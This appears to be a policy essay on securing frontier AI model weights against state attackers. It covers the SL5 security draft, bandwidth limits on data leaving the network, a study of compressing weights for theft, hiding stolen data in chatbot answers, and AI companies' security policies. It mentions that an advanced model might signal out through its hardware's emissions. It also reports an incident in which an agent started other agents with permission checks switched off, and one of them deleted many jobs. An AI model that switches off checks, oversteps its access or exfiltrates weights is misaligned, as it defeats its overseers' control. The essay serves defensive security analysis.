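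The aim is for companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to adopt it within six months of deciding to. The leading companies are still far from it; *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, put them at about SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does unless something changes.

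### A network with no way in from outside

The outermost layer is an air gap: the company develops, trains and runs its models on a network with no connection to any other. This layer is there because a state has many zero-day exploits and can try them from abroad against anything the company connects to the internet. Without a connection, the state has to get a person, a device or a signal across the air gap.

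The network can still span several sites, such as an office in San Francisco and a data centre in another US state. Traffic between them passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a backdoor in one is not enough to expose it. Crypto AG's customers would have been much safer with a second device from another manufacturer. The term "air gap" is slightly loose here, because the encrypted traffic runs through long cables that a nation-state can tap. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even several encryptors in a row can secure such a link.

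Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, got into a plant whose control computers had no internet connection. The attackers infected Iranian engineering firms that worked on industrial control systems, and the malware spread on USB sticks. It used four Windows zero-days, including one in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, which let it infect a computer when someone opened the stick's folder. It also carried digital signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. Journalists later reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped to get an early version inside. The malware needed no instructions once inside, because its makers had programmed it to recognise the plant's equipment.

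Stuxnet was about half a megabyte and only had to get into an air-gapped network. Someone stealing a one-terabyte model has to get two million times as much data out. An air gap therefore protects better against theft than against sabotage, provided that something also limits how much data can leave.

### Weight enclaves

The weights sit in sealed sections of the network called weight enclaves. An enclave holds only the systems that must read the weights directly, including those for training, fine-tuning, answering prompts and studying the model's inner workings. Every program must pass tests and carry a digital signature before it can run there, and nobody can type new code into a live machine. Experiments that AI models design and run themselves take place on confined machines outside the enclave.

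This layer is for the case where a state has recruited a company engineer or taken over their account. The air gap doesn't help here, because the engineer is allowed on the wider network. But the engineer can't run a program to copy the weights alongside them unless it passes testing and is signed, and any sensitive operation on the weights also needs a second person.

Each enclave occupies a single building and has no direct network connection to any other enclave. To move out more data than the enclave's limit allows, the company has to carry it on encrypted disks.

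### How slow is slow enough?

The limit on outgoing data is the last defence if everything else fails. It caps how fast data can leave the enclave and, as RAND advised, does so in hardware. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic, but in the network rather than in hardware. The time needed to copy a model is

time = size / rate

Sending a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) at 1 megabit per second, which is slow for a home connection, takes about 93 days. If the thief first compresses the model sixteenfold, it takes less than six days.

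A defender has to work the other way, starting from how long the limit must hold:

highest safe rate = size / (compression × time)

For a one-terabyte model this gives, in kilobits per second:

| The limit must hold for | No compression | Sixteenfold | Hundredfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 254 | 15.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 years | 85 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 years | 51 | 3.2 | 0.5 |

Even the slowest rates, which are those of a 1980s modem, can carry a fair amount of text. At 3.2 kilobits per second, 34 megabytes can leave each day. That is about 5.7 million words, enough for each of 500 researchers to read 11,000 words of output a day. Images, detailed logs and recordings of a model's internal activity would soon use up the allowance.

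Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to choose a figure for its own models. They suggest ways to save capacity, such as removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, sending totals instead of raw results, and putting the systems that need the most data inside the enclave. The method relies on a model being far larger than anything that needs to leave, so it would protect a small model poorly.

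### The compression experiment

The sixteenfold figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026), which starts from a difference between what companies and thieves need from a compressed model. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, so the compressed version has to work quickly as it is. A thief can accept a version that barely works and repair it with extra training after the theft.

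The researchers split each layer's weights into small groups, found a limited set of typical groups, called a codebook, and replaced each group with the number of its closest entry. They compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times, and stored a scaling factor for each group. To recover the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the codebook and trained the model further on ordinary text and sample instructions.

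They tested this on two small open models from Alibaba. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | | 56.5% |
| Compressed and retrained | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| Compressed and retrained | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| Compressed and retrained | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
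| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | | 70.5% |
| Compressed and retrained | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| Compressed and retrained | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| Compressed and retrained | 1.52 | 11 | 48.5% |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points. The researchers call this sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The repair training used a billion tokens, about one seven-thousandth of the original training data. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same training, so the compressed copy must have kept the original model's knowledge.

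The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at elevenfold compression, possibly because it had only a twentieth as much retraining. A state could do far more. The exam may overstate how well the smaller model held up. On ordinary web text, the smaller model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by about a third at 1.15 bits.

Brown and colleagues think bigger models may compress better, perhaps to a hundredth of their size or less. They base this on Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, whose weights stayed close to the originals when compressed to 0.1 bits each. They did not test how well the compressed model answered questions, so the hundredfold column in the earlier table is a worst case.

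The sixteenfold figure assumes the model starts at 16 bits per weight, but a trillion-weight model that fills one terabyte already uses only eight. Compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight would make it seven times smaller. Copying it at 1 megabit per second would then take 13 days rather than six, which is still a seventh of the time the defender might have expected.

As a defence, the researchers also trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this raised the cost of compression by only 3–10%. They considered regularly changing the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. A thief can undo much of this mathematically, though the researchers found it hard to recover a whole model.

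They preferred the third defence, a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use. Adding it to a layer takes a tenth of a second, and it survived a short period of further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark could help trace a model that a gang has published, but it does little against an intelligence service that runs its copy in secret, because the owner never examines that copy.

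### An attacker with years to spend

Against criminals, a limit on outgoing data mainly gives the company more time to detect the theft. At 1 megabit per second, a gang would need 93 days to copy the model, and would have to stay hidden that long before it could earn anything. But the BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, long enough to copy the whole model four times at that rate.

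A limit meant for states therefore has to make theft take longer than the model stays valuable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a theft that finishes before anyone can react, one that takes days or weeks, and one so slow that the model is obsolete by the time the last piece arrives. Good monitoring can deal with the second kind, but a hard limit should make only the third possible.

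How strict the limit must be depends on how long a model stays worth stealing. *After Mythos*, from the American think tank IAPS, puts China's AI developers seven to eight months behind the leading American ones. If the gap stays that small, a copy that takes two years to arrive is of little use to a Chinese laboratory. But the gap could grow, especially if an American company automates its research first, and a state with weaker developers might want even an old model. Protecting a model for five years instead of one requires a limit five times as strict.

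The limit also has to apply to the combined output of all copies of the model. If ten enclaves each send out 3.2 kilobits per second, an intruder in all of them can steal a different tenth of the model from each and have all of it in six months instead of five years.

A slower theft gives the defender more chances to detect it. Brown and colleagues assume that a company has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft on any given day. At that rate, an attacker who needs five years has an 84% chance of being caught first, compared with 9% for one who needs 93 days. This calculation treats each day's chance of detection as independent, but an intruder who has learned how the monitoring works may be no easier to find in the fourth year than in the first.

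### Buildings that leak nothing

All of this hardware belongs in the draft's "red zones", which follow the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret material. They have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and no windows unless a safety code requires one. People enter through two doors that never open at the same time, so nobody can slip in behind them. Only staff with the company's own highest clearance may enter without an escort, and even they may never go in alone.

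The rules are meant to protect against a state that can keep people and equipment near a building for months. The walls of a red zone block radio signals, and filters smooth the power supply, to close off side channels. Racks that handle the most sensitive models need their own metal enclosure that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might one day send messages out by varying its machine's emissions.

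Equipment for reading such signals can be cheap, as the $3,000 key-extraction experiment showed, but criminals have easier ways to make money than sitting outside a data centre for weeks. Shielding is therefore among the clearest examples of spending that makes sense only against a state. It is also hard to add later, so a company has to decide on it before construction starts. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels.

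### Chips that keep the host machine out

An AI chip sits in an ordinary server, the host, which loads the chip's programs and can usually access its memory. A state might take over the host with a zero-day or by altering its firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine before the operating system loads. The state could then read everything in the chip's memory, however well the company had encrypted the stored files.

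Under the draft, the chip controls what the host can see, and the host cannot override it. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them internally and encrypts anything it sends back. Data also stays encrypted on the cables between chips, in case someone taps one. The chip runs only signed code, can prove to another machine that nobody has altered its firmware, and resists physical tampering, perhaps by erasing its secrets when someone opens it.

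Current chips do not fully provide this protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor for it, and the makers of commercial chips still don't promise that their products will withstand physical attacks. Even if a chip runs only signed code, an attacker who controls the host may be able to run approved operations in an order nobody intended, so that individually harmless steps together copy the weights. The chip could refuse any sequence not on an approved list, or the company could combine many small operations into a few large ones and check each of those. It is unclear whether either would be practical for everyday research.

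An AI company can't fix most of this by itself. Chip makers decide on security features years before a chip goes on sale, so a feature missing from this year's designs may also be missing from chips sold in 2028.

### Suppliers and outside data

A state can own a supplier, order it to cooperate, or intercept a delivery and alter its contents. The draft therefore requires a company to keep a list of its suppliers ranked by importance, pass its security rules on to their subcontractors, and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The company should also inspect important parts, for example by X-ray, before first use and from time to time afterwards.

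Where possible, the company should buy from several sources. That works for encryption devices, but only a few manufacturers make advanced AI chips, so a company that distrusts one of them may have no other supplier. Inspecting a sample will not reveal a well-hidden change that the manufacturer made to every chip.

Training data is also part of the supply chain, and a state can poison it. Under the draft, outside data goes into a quarantine area that is physically separate from the internal network. Software screens the data, and people review whatever it flags. The company also records which version of the software checked which data, so it can rescreen old data when the software improves.

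The volume of data makes human review difficult. Suppose the software flags 0.1% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens (both figures are invented). Reviewers would then have about 11 billion words to read, which would take one person 375 working years at 250 words a minute. The draft allows reviewers to check a sample instead, but a sample could easily miss 250 poisoned documents.

### How existing standards compare

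Data centres already follow security standards, and customers often insist on them. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, compares the most widely used standards with the needs of a single-owner data centre that trains frontier models. These standards include NIST's general catalogue of security controls, the international standard ISO 27001, and SOC 2, which many American technology companies use. The study's main finding is that none of the common standards was designed for AI training, although many of their controls remain useful.

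Ordinary standards focus on traffic that enters or leaves a building, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between chips inside the cluster, often too fast for the usual inspection tools. Training runs also save checkpoints so that they can restart after a fault. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the unfinished model, but an ordinary standard might treat it only as a backup. Few standards outside secret government work cover radio emissions in much detail.

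NIST published its own draft in July 2026. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, agree that AI data centres lack established standards. They focus particularly on the small controllers that let administrators restart and repair servers remotely. An intruder who compromises one of these can keep access even after the operating system is fully reinstalled, which would suit a state that plans to stay for years.

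The NIST draft is much less demanding than the SL5 one. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power, cooling, staff and supply chain to separate work. It mentions state-sponsored attackers but does not specify how capable an attacker its measures should stop. It offers limits on outgoing data as an option for some high-security sites, whereas the SL5 design depends on them. This lower standard is reasonable for guidance that has to suit ordinary operators, but a company could follow all of it and still lose its weights to an OC5 operation.

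Other standards have begun to mention models. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, lists 247 control objectives for AI, 13 of them in a section on model security that includes protecting weights.

The SL5 draft builds on NIST's general catalogue and lists only what a company must add or change, an approach the Foundation for American Innovation had recommended a month earlier. This saves work for companies that already use the catalogue. Version 0.1 is far from complete, and later versions are to add most of the controls in existing high-security standards. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, though Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such a certificate would mean much.

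### What it would cost

The rules would affect researchers' daily work. Researchers studying a model's inner workings usually try an idea, look at the result and change a line of code. If every change in the enclave needed a day (an invented figure) for testing and signing, twenty attempts would take a month of working days instead of an afternoon. A company could reduce the delay by approving flexible tools in advance, but an intruder could also do more with those tools.

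In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) warned that the strict separation of teams common in secret government work would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also doubted that leading engineers would move to the desert to be near a data centre. The draft partly addresses this by permitting offices in cities, but they have to meet the same building rules, so their staff would still work without phones or video calls.

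Training a model across several sites might become impossible under the SL5 draft. AI companies want to do more of this because one site may not have enough power. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together almost in real time. Under the draft, enclaves can't connect directly, and a large model's updates would far exceed the limit on outgoing data.

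Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest that sites could exchange updates once a day on disks. Some training methods need much less contact between sites than usual. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, for example, lets sites exchange updates every few hundred steps. But at ten seconds a step, a day contains 8,640 steps, and it is unclear how well a frontier model would learn if its sites went that long between exchanges. The alternative is one very large site, which is easier to guard against spies but gives an enemy a single target to bomb.

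Serving the public is harder still. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes. With 100 million users, three terabytes would leave the data centre each day. An intruder who could replace the answers with weights could steal three copies of a one-terabyte model in that time. Limiting outgoing data to 3.2 kilobits per second would leave enough capacity for only about 1,100 typical users.

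An intruder could not replace whole answers unnoticed, but could hide a little data in the choice of words. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief with 200,000 accounts who uses a tenth of each answer to smuggle out a model about the size of GPT-4. Their formula gives 16 years for the full weights and about six months if the thief compresses them 32-fold. If the chance of detection is 0.1% each day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.2% to 83%. If each user also receives one image a day, stealing the compressed copy takes less than four days.

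Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose checking the model's answers for hidden data. A separate, trusted machine repeats the model's calculation with the same random numbers and looks for words that the model would not have produced. Small differences between machines leave some room for hidden data, but in a test on a 30-billion-weight model the method cut this to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte a day, copying the weights would take more than 200 days instead of one, though compressing them sixteenfold would cut that to about 13 days.

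A company could also send less data. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used specially trained models to compress chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size. They also tried a more extreme method, in which a strong model stays behind the limit on outgoing data and answers only yes or no. Anthropic's small Haiku model attempted a problem, asked the much stronger Opus model ten questions, and revised its answer. Each reply is one bit, so even a limit of 3.2 kilobits per second would allow 27 million problems a day.

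The results don't yet justify building a service this way. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Haiku corrected 7.9% of the answers it had got wrong and Opus had got right. It corrected 6.5% when it answered its own questions, so Opus added very little. In these tests Opus could also see the correct answer, which it would not have with a real customer's problem.

Thiergart said in 2025 that it was an open question whether a company could serve users at SL5. A company could sell weaker models from ordinary data centres and keep its strongest one for its own research, but it would then lose the income that pays for much of that research. There is no public estimate of the cost, and IAPS has proposed a small government-backed trial to find out how much secure service would cost.

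## How AI companies' safety policies treat state attackers

The SL5 draft is a proposal that AI companies are free to ignore. Their own promises about model theft are in their published safety policies, which set out the precautions a company will take as its models become more dangerous. These policies are mainly about preventing catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. They cover theft because a thief can train a stolen model to stop refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's policy has the longest public history, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Its promises about state attackers became weaker over that time.

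### 2023: making theft expensive

Anthropic (2023) modelled its first safety policy on biosafety levels, the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). These are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5, although Anthropic consulted RAND's researchers about the security measures. At ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, it promised to protect the weights from opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3, it promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not do so "without significant expense".

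That second promise is weaker than it sounds. In the earlier example, the state spent $4 million on each attempt, which most people would call a significant expense, and still gained more than it spent. Anthropic also didn't say how it would measure the expense, and a state that already owns a suitable exploit would spend far less.

Anthropic set a much higher goal for ASL-4, that theft should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even with help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself. The company suggested confidential computing and physical security like that of intelligence agencies, and expected the work to need new research and several years of planning. But it called all this an early guess. It firmly promised only two procedural steps, to define tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model and to pause if its models became too capable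 for its safeguards.

### 2025: a list of attackers

Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025). By then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had replaced the promise about expense with lists of the attackers the standard did and did not cover. The standard covered activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new attack chains or a recruited insider, and about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing.

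A footnote narrowed the entry for employees. Anthropic promised strong controls only against insiders who had no access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who had this access, or could request it temporarily, counted as a "sophisticated" insider and was out of scope. "Sophisticated" here refers to a person's access rather than their skill. All twelve engineers in the opening example would be out of scope, including one who simply copied the model file for money.

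Anthropic published this version eight days before it activated ASL-3. Critics pointed out that the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, so the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Narrowing a promise is better than claiming protection the company doesn't have, but the timing suggests Anthropic fitted the standard to its existing defences.

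The lists are also hard to apply because they define attackers partly by who they are and partly by how they attack. The last column of this table is inferred from the policy's wording, supposing that each attacker had been after Anthropic's weights.

| Attacker | Method | Covered by ASL-3 in 2025? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lapsus$ | An employee's login | Yes |
| Midnight Blizzard | A guessed password | Unclear: a state with a chosen target but an ordinary method |
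| BRICKSTORM intruders | A zero-day, in at least one case | Probably not, if they work for a state |
| Employee with no access to the weights' systems | Looking for a way in | Yes |
| Employee with that access | Copying the file | No |

### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

While this version was in force, critics argued that Anthropic was probably violating it. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by other technology companies, some of which build competing models. The standard covered corporate espionage teams, so it should have covered a team at one of these cloud providers that tried to steal the weights from the provider's own machines. The critics doubted that Anthropic could stop such a team.

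An Anthropic employee replied that his impression was that the company was highly protected against every group on its list. He took this to include staff at partner companies who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. He added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

This responds to the accusation but doesn't settle it. Anthropic had promised in its policy to document how its models would meet the standard on a partner's premises, so it had at least considered the problem. Outsiders would need to see that document, and probably the partners' own security arrangements, to decide who was right. The critics were right, though, that Anthropic depends on its cloud providers, much as the State Department depended on Microsoft.

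### 2026: from a requirement to a recommendation

In May 2025, Anthropic still required at least ASL-4 security for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. The company described ASL-4 security as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries", but it had not yet written the standard.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It put protection against states among the recommendations. Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could help well-resourced teams create new biological weapons, and for models that could automate top research teams. It says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally.

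| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security at ASL-3 | States can steal the weights only at significant expense | No claim to stop states that target Anthropic | Keep these protections or improve them |
| Security for more dangerous models | Theft prohibitively costly for states, as an early guess | Protection against states, required at one threshold | SL4, recommended for the whole industry |
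| If the company falls short | Pause | Don't train or deploy the model | Publish its reasoning on whether the benefits justify the risks |

Anthropic's own plans at the highest threshold include "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and logging all critical development work so that AI can search the records for spies. Its list of policy updates shows that it had launched the moonshot projects by April. Anthropic is promising only to try, which is reasonable when nobody yet knows how to stop such attackers, but the research will not provide protection until it succeeds.

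Even the recommendation may fall short of Anthropic's stated aim, which is for developers to show that theft would not help users "backed by top-tier states" to cause a catastrophe. SL4 does not cover a leading state's top-priority operations, and the SL5 draft calls for security one level higher at much the same kind of company.

The recommendation also exempts developers from defending against attackers who are themselves bound by a credible safety regime. Such a regime would have to stop its members from spying as well as from building dangerous models. The United States and China agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking, but American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

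### The argument about acting alone

Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. It argues that if it stopped to improve its safeguards while its rivals carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose much of its influence and its ability to do safety research. The burden of security matters in this argument mainly because rivals might not take on the same burden.

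The argument fits theft quite well when several companies have similar models. Suppose there are four, and a state has a 20% chance of stealing each one's model in a year (all figures are invented). The chance that the state gets at least one is 59%. If one company spends heavily and cuts its risk to 2%, the state's chance falls only to 50%. If all four do so, it falls to 8%.

But if a company's model is clearly the best, a state can't get an equally good one from anyone else. Spending by that company would cut the state's chance of getting such a model from 20% to 2%, whatever the company's rivals do. Anthropic may have been in this position in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called an unreleased Anthropic model known as Model 2 probably the best in the world.

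The argument is also stronger against a pause than against better security. Limiting outgoing data or requiring a second person for every copy slows researchers down, but a company can keep training models while it adds these measures. But a company that adopted the air gap and special buildings of an SL5 system could lose its customers.

Anthropic partly answers its own objection with a separate set of commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. For each danger, its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, also estimates both how much Anthropic's models add to the existing risk and how high the risk would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The second estimate makes it harder for a company to excuse weak security by citing its rivals' behaviour.

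### Was it a broken promise?

thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon" when they made important decisions. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company had never defined the ASL-4 standard in detail, and that no model had reached the threshold that would have triggered it. Anthropic (2026) called the policy voluntary and said that it had learned about the policy's shortcomings.

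The critics are right that Anthropic dropped a commitment, even if it was a conditional one. A company agrees in advance that a certain capability will require a certain defence so that it can't reconsider when the defence turns out to be expensive. If Anthropic had reached the threshold under the old policy without protection against states, it would have had to hold the model back or publicly break its commitment, whereas under the new policy it can go ahead and explain why.

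The thresholds have also changed. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research was met by a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it was met either by a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or by a doubling of the pace of progress that plausibly came from automation. SL4 remained a recommendation. The new wording is more precise and not obviously easier to stay under. But thezvi expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold once a model that seems harmless has crossed it, and would like companies to honour such limits even when the model seems harmless.

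### What Anthropic admitted in August 2026

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed the existence of Model 2, which staff use heavily for coding and other work and which the company has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model inside the company prevents outsiders from misusing or distilling it through a public interface, but attackers could still steal the weights once the company has trained them.

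ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, describes the appendix on weight security. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days are out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that higher bar.

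The company also expects defence to get harder, because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and because AI is improving attackers' skills faster than defenders can respond. Its success against distillation may add to the problem, since a rival that can't copy a model through its public interface has more reason to steal the weights. This is plausible, but few of the companies doing the copying could steal weights themselves. Most would need a government to do it and share the weights with them.

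The report lists ten security controls. Among other measures, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave, requires two people to approve access to the weights, allows only approved programs to run, and makes administrators log in to its cloud accounts again every hour. Most of these would hinder a state as well as a criminal. The hourly login, for example, would shorten the life of a stolen session, but it would not stop an attacker who can forge new credentials, as Storm-0558 could.

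Readers can't easily judge how well the controls work, because Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. Anthropic has a good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers. But a limit on outgoing data may offer very little protection if it has a large exception, and readers can't tell whether Anthropic's limit has any exceptions.

The same report describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which an insider stealing for a state would take care not to do. The company has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee and every use of the sensitive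 clusters.

### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found both OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the paper the companies were at or just below SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

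The lower assessment came from Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how well both companies protect themselves. She told the paper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what is needed to defend against China.

Anthropic objected to the story's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair complaint, since an outsider can't see whether a control works or whether an old server lacks it. But the lack of access could make an assessment too lenient as well as too harsh, because reviewers might miss a forgotten account like the one Midnight Blizzard used to get into Microsoft, or a good defence that Anthropic keeps secret.

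The rating also roughly fits Anthropic's own statements. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but ASL-3 excludes insiders who can access the systems that hold the weights. A company that did only what ASL-3 requires would therefore be just below SL3, despite the similar name. Anthropic's two-person approval partly closes that gap. This reasoning doesn't apply to OpenAI, which has published less about which attackers it expects to stop.

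Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought AI companies' spending on security didn't match the dangers they describe. She thought they could do much more and should be required to. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) adds that stronger security could cost the companies heavily.

Paying for staff may not be the main obstacle. In 2025 Anthropic expected ASL-3 to need 5–10% of its employees in security and related work. At a hypothetical company of 3,000 people, that would be 150 to 300, more than the roughly 100 that RAND suggests for SL4. But secure buildings and chips take years to obtain, so Neuberger's criticism applies most to spending that companies put off.

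Companies are at least recruiting people who know how state intelligence services work. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A former intelligence officer may notice when a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit an engineer, which an ordinary security team could easily miss.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

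Other developers' policies differ mainly in how clearly they specify the attacker. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels (SLs). It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires a "High" security standard for models with high-risk abilities. It lists types of control, such as restricted access and independent audits, but gives no RAND security level and doesn't commit the company to stopping any particular class of attacker. The framework xAI published in August 2025 has the plainest goal, which is to keep the company's critical model information from motivated non-state attackers.

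| Developer and date of policy | Whom it aims to stop | What it offers against states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Criminals, activists, corporate spies, some insiders | Research projects, and SL4 as a recommendation for the industry |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Depends on the model, from SL2 upwards | SL4 for models that could automate AI research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not specified | A halt to development at the "Critical" level until it has defined suitable safeguards |
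| xAI, August 2025 | Motivated non-state attackers | No specific promise |

Google's framework requires SL2 for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, which is surprisingly low. A serious criminal gang could get past SL2 defences, and so could many insiders. Even under its weakened policy, Anthropic asks for stronger security at a similar level of danger. But these are minimums, and Google may well protect its models better than its framework requires.

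Google and OpenAI also have escape clauses that resemble Anthropic's collective-action argument. Google says its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, after checking that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Each company can therefore wait for the others, while a state needs only one company with a good model and poor security.

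### What "out of scope" means

When a company puts an attacker out of scope, it does not claim that its defences will stop that attacker, and testers don't count a successful attack by that attacker as a failure to meet the standard. Anthropic's two-person approval and limits on outgoing data would still slow a state down, and the employee who defended its compliance said that the company would treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

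Anthropic gave different reasons for excluding states in May 2025 and August 2026. In 2025, it expected further testing to show that the model would not meaningfully increase states' ability to do harm. That judgement was defensible, because a state with its own weapons scientists might gain little from a chatbot that helps undergraduates. In 2026, Anthropic said that neither it nor anyone else could yet meet the required standard.

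The first reason has become much harder to defend. Anthropic held its Mythos 5 model back from general release because tests showed a large advance in its hacking ability. A state that stole such a model could use it without the safeguards Anthropic considered necessary for public use.

Anthropic's overall risk ratings leave out much of the harm that theft by a state could do. Its policy covers four kinds of catastrophe, and offensive hacking is not one of them, as both ai.rud.is and thezvi point out. The policy also leaves out thefts that merely let a rival government catch up. A reader who sees that Anthropic rates all four risks as "low" could easily conclude that theft by a state is a small problem.

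Even so, a company helps others by stating openly which attackers it can't stop. A government then knows not to rely on the company to keep a model from a foreign intelligence service, and a customer can decide what to share. They learn little from OpenAI's less specific wording. If the pessimists among RAND's experts are right, a company that claimed to stop every state would be misleading people. Anthropic did not have to admit the gap, and thezvi, who criticises much of the August report, credits the company with revealing alarming things it could have kept quiet.

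But the admission doesn't make the weights any safer, and it could become routine. If every developer reports each year that nobody meets the standard, none of them looks worse than the others, and people will take the warning less seriously even as the models become more valuable to steal. Outside reviewers could help by reading the parts Anthropic has blacked out and saying publicly whether the defences are improving. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for an external review of a risk report but did not do so in August.

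## What governments could provide or require

The former White House official Anne Neuberger thinks AI companies should be required to spend more on security. One economic argument for this is that a company pays the whole cost of keeping a foreign state out, but much of the benefit goes to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

Suppose the theft of a model would cost its maker $5 billion in lost business and everyone else $45 billion, for example through cyberattacks. A security programme costing $2 billion a year would cut the chance of theft that year by 20 percentage points (all figures are invented). The company would spend $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion, so it declines. For the country as a whole, the same programme avoids an expected loss of $10 billion. The company buys the protection if

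*d* × *L* > *K*

while the public would want it to if

*d* × (*L* + *H*) > *K*

where *d* is the cut in the chance of theft, *L* is the company's loss, *H* is the harm to others and *K* is the cost.

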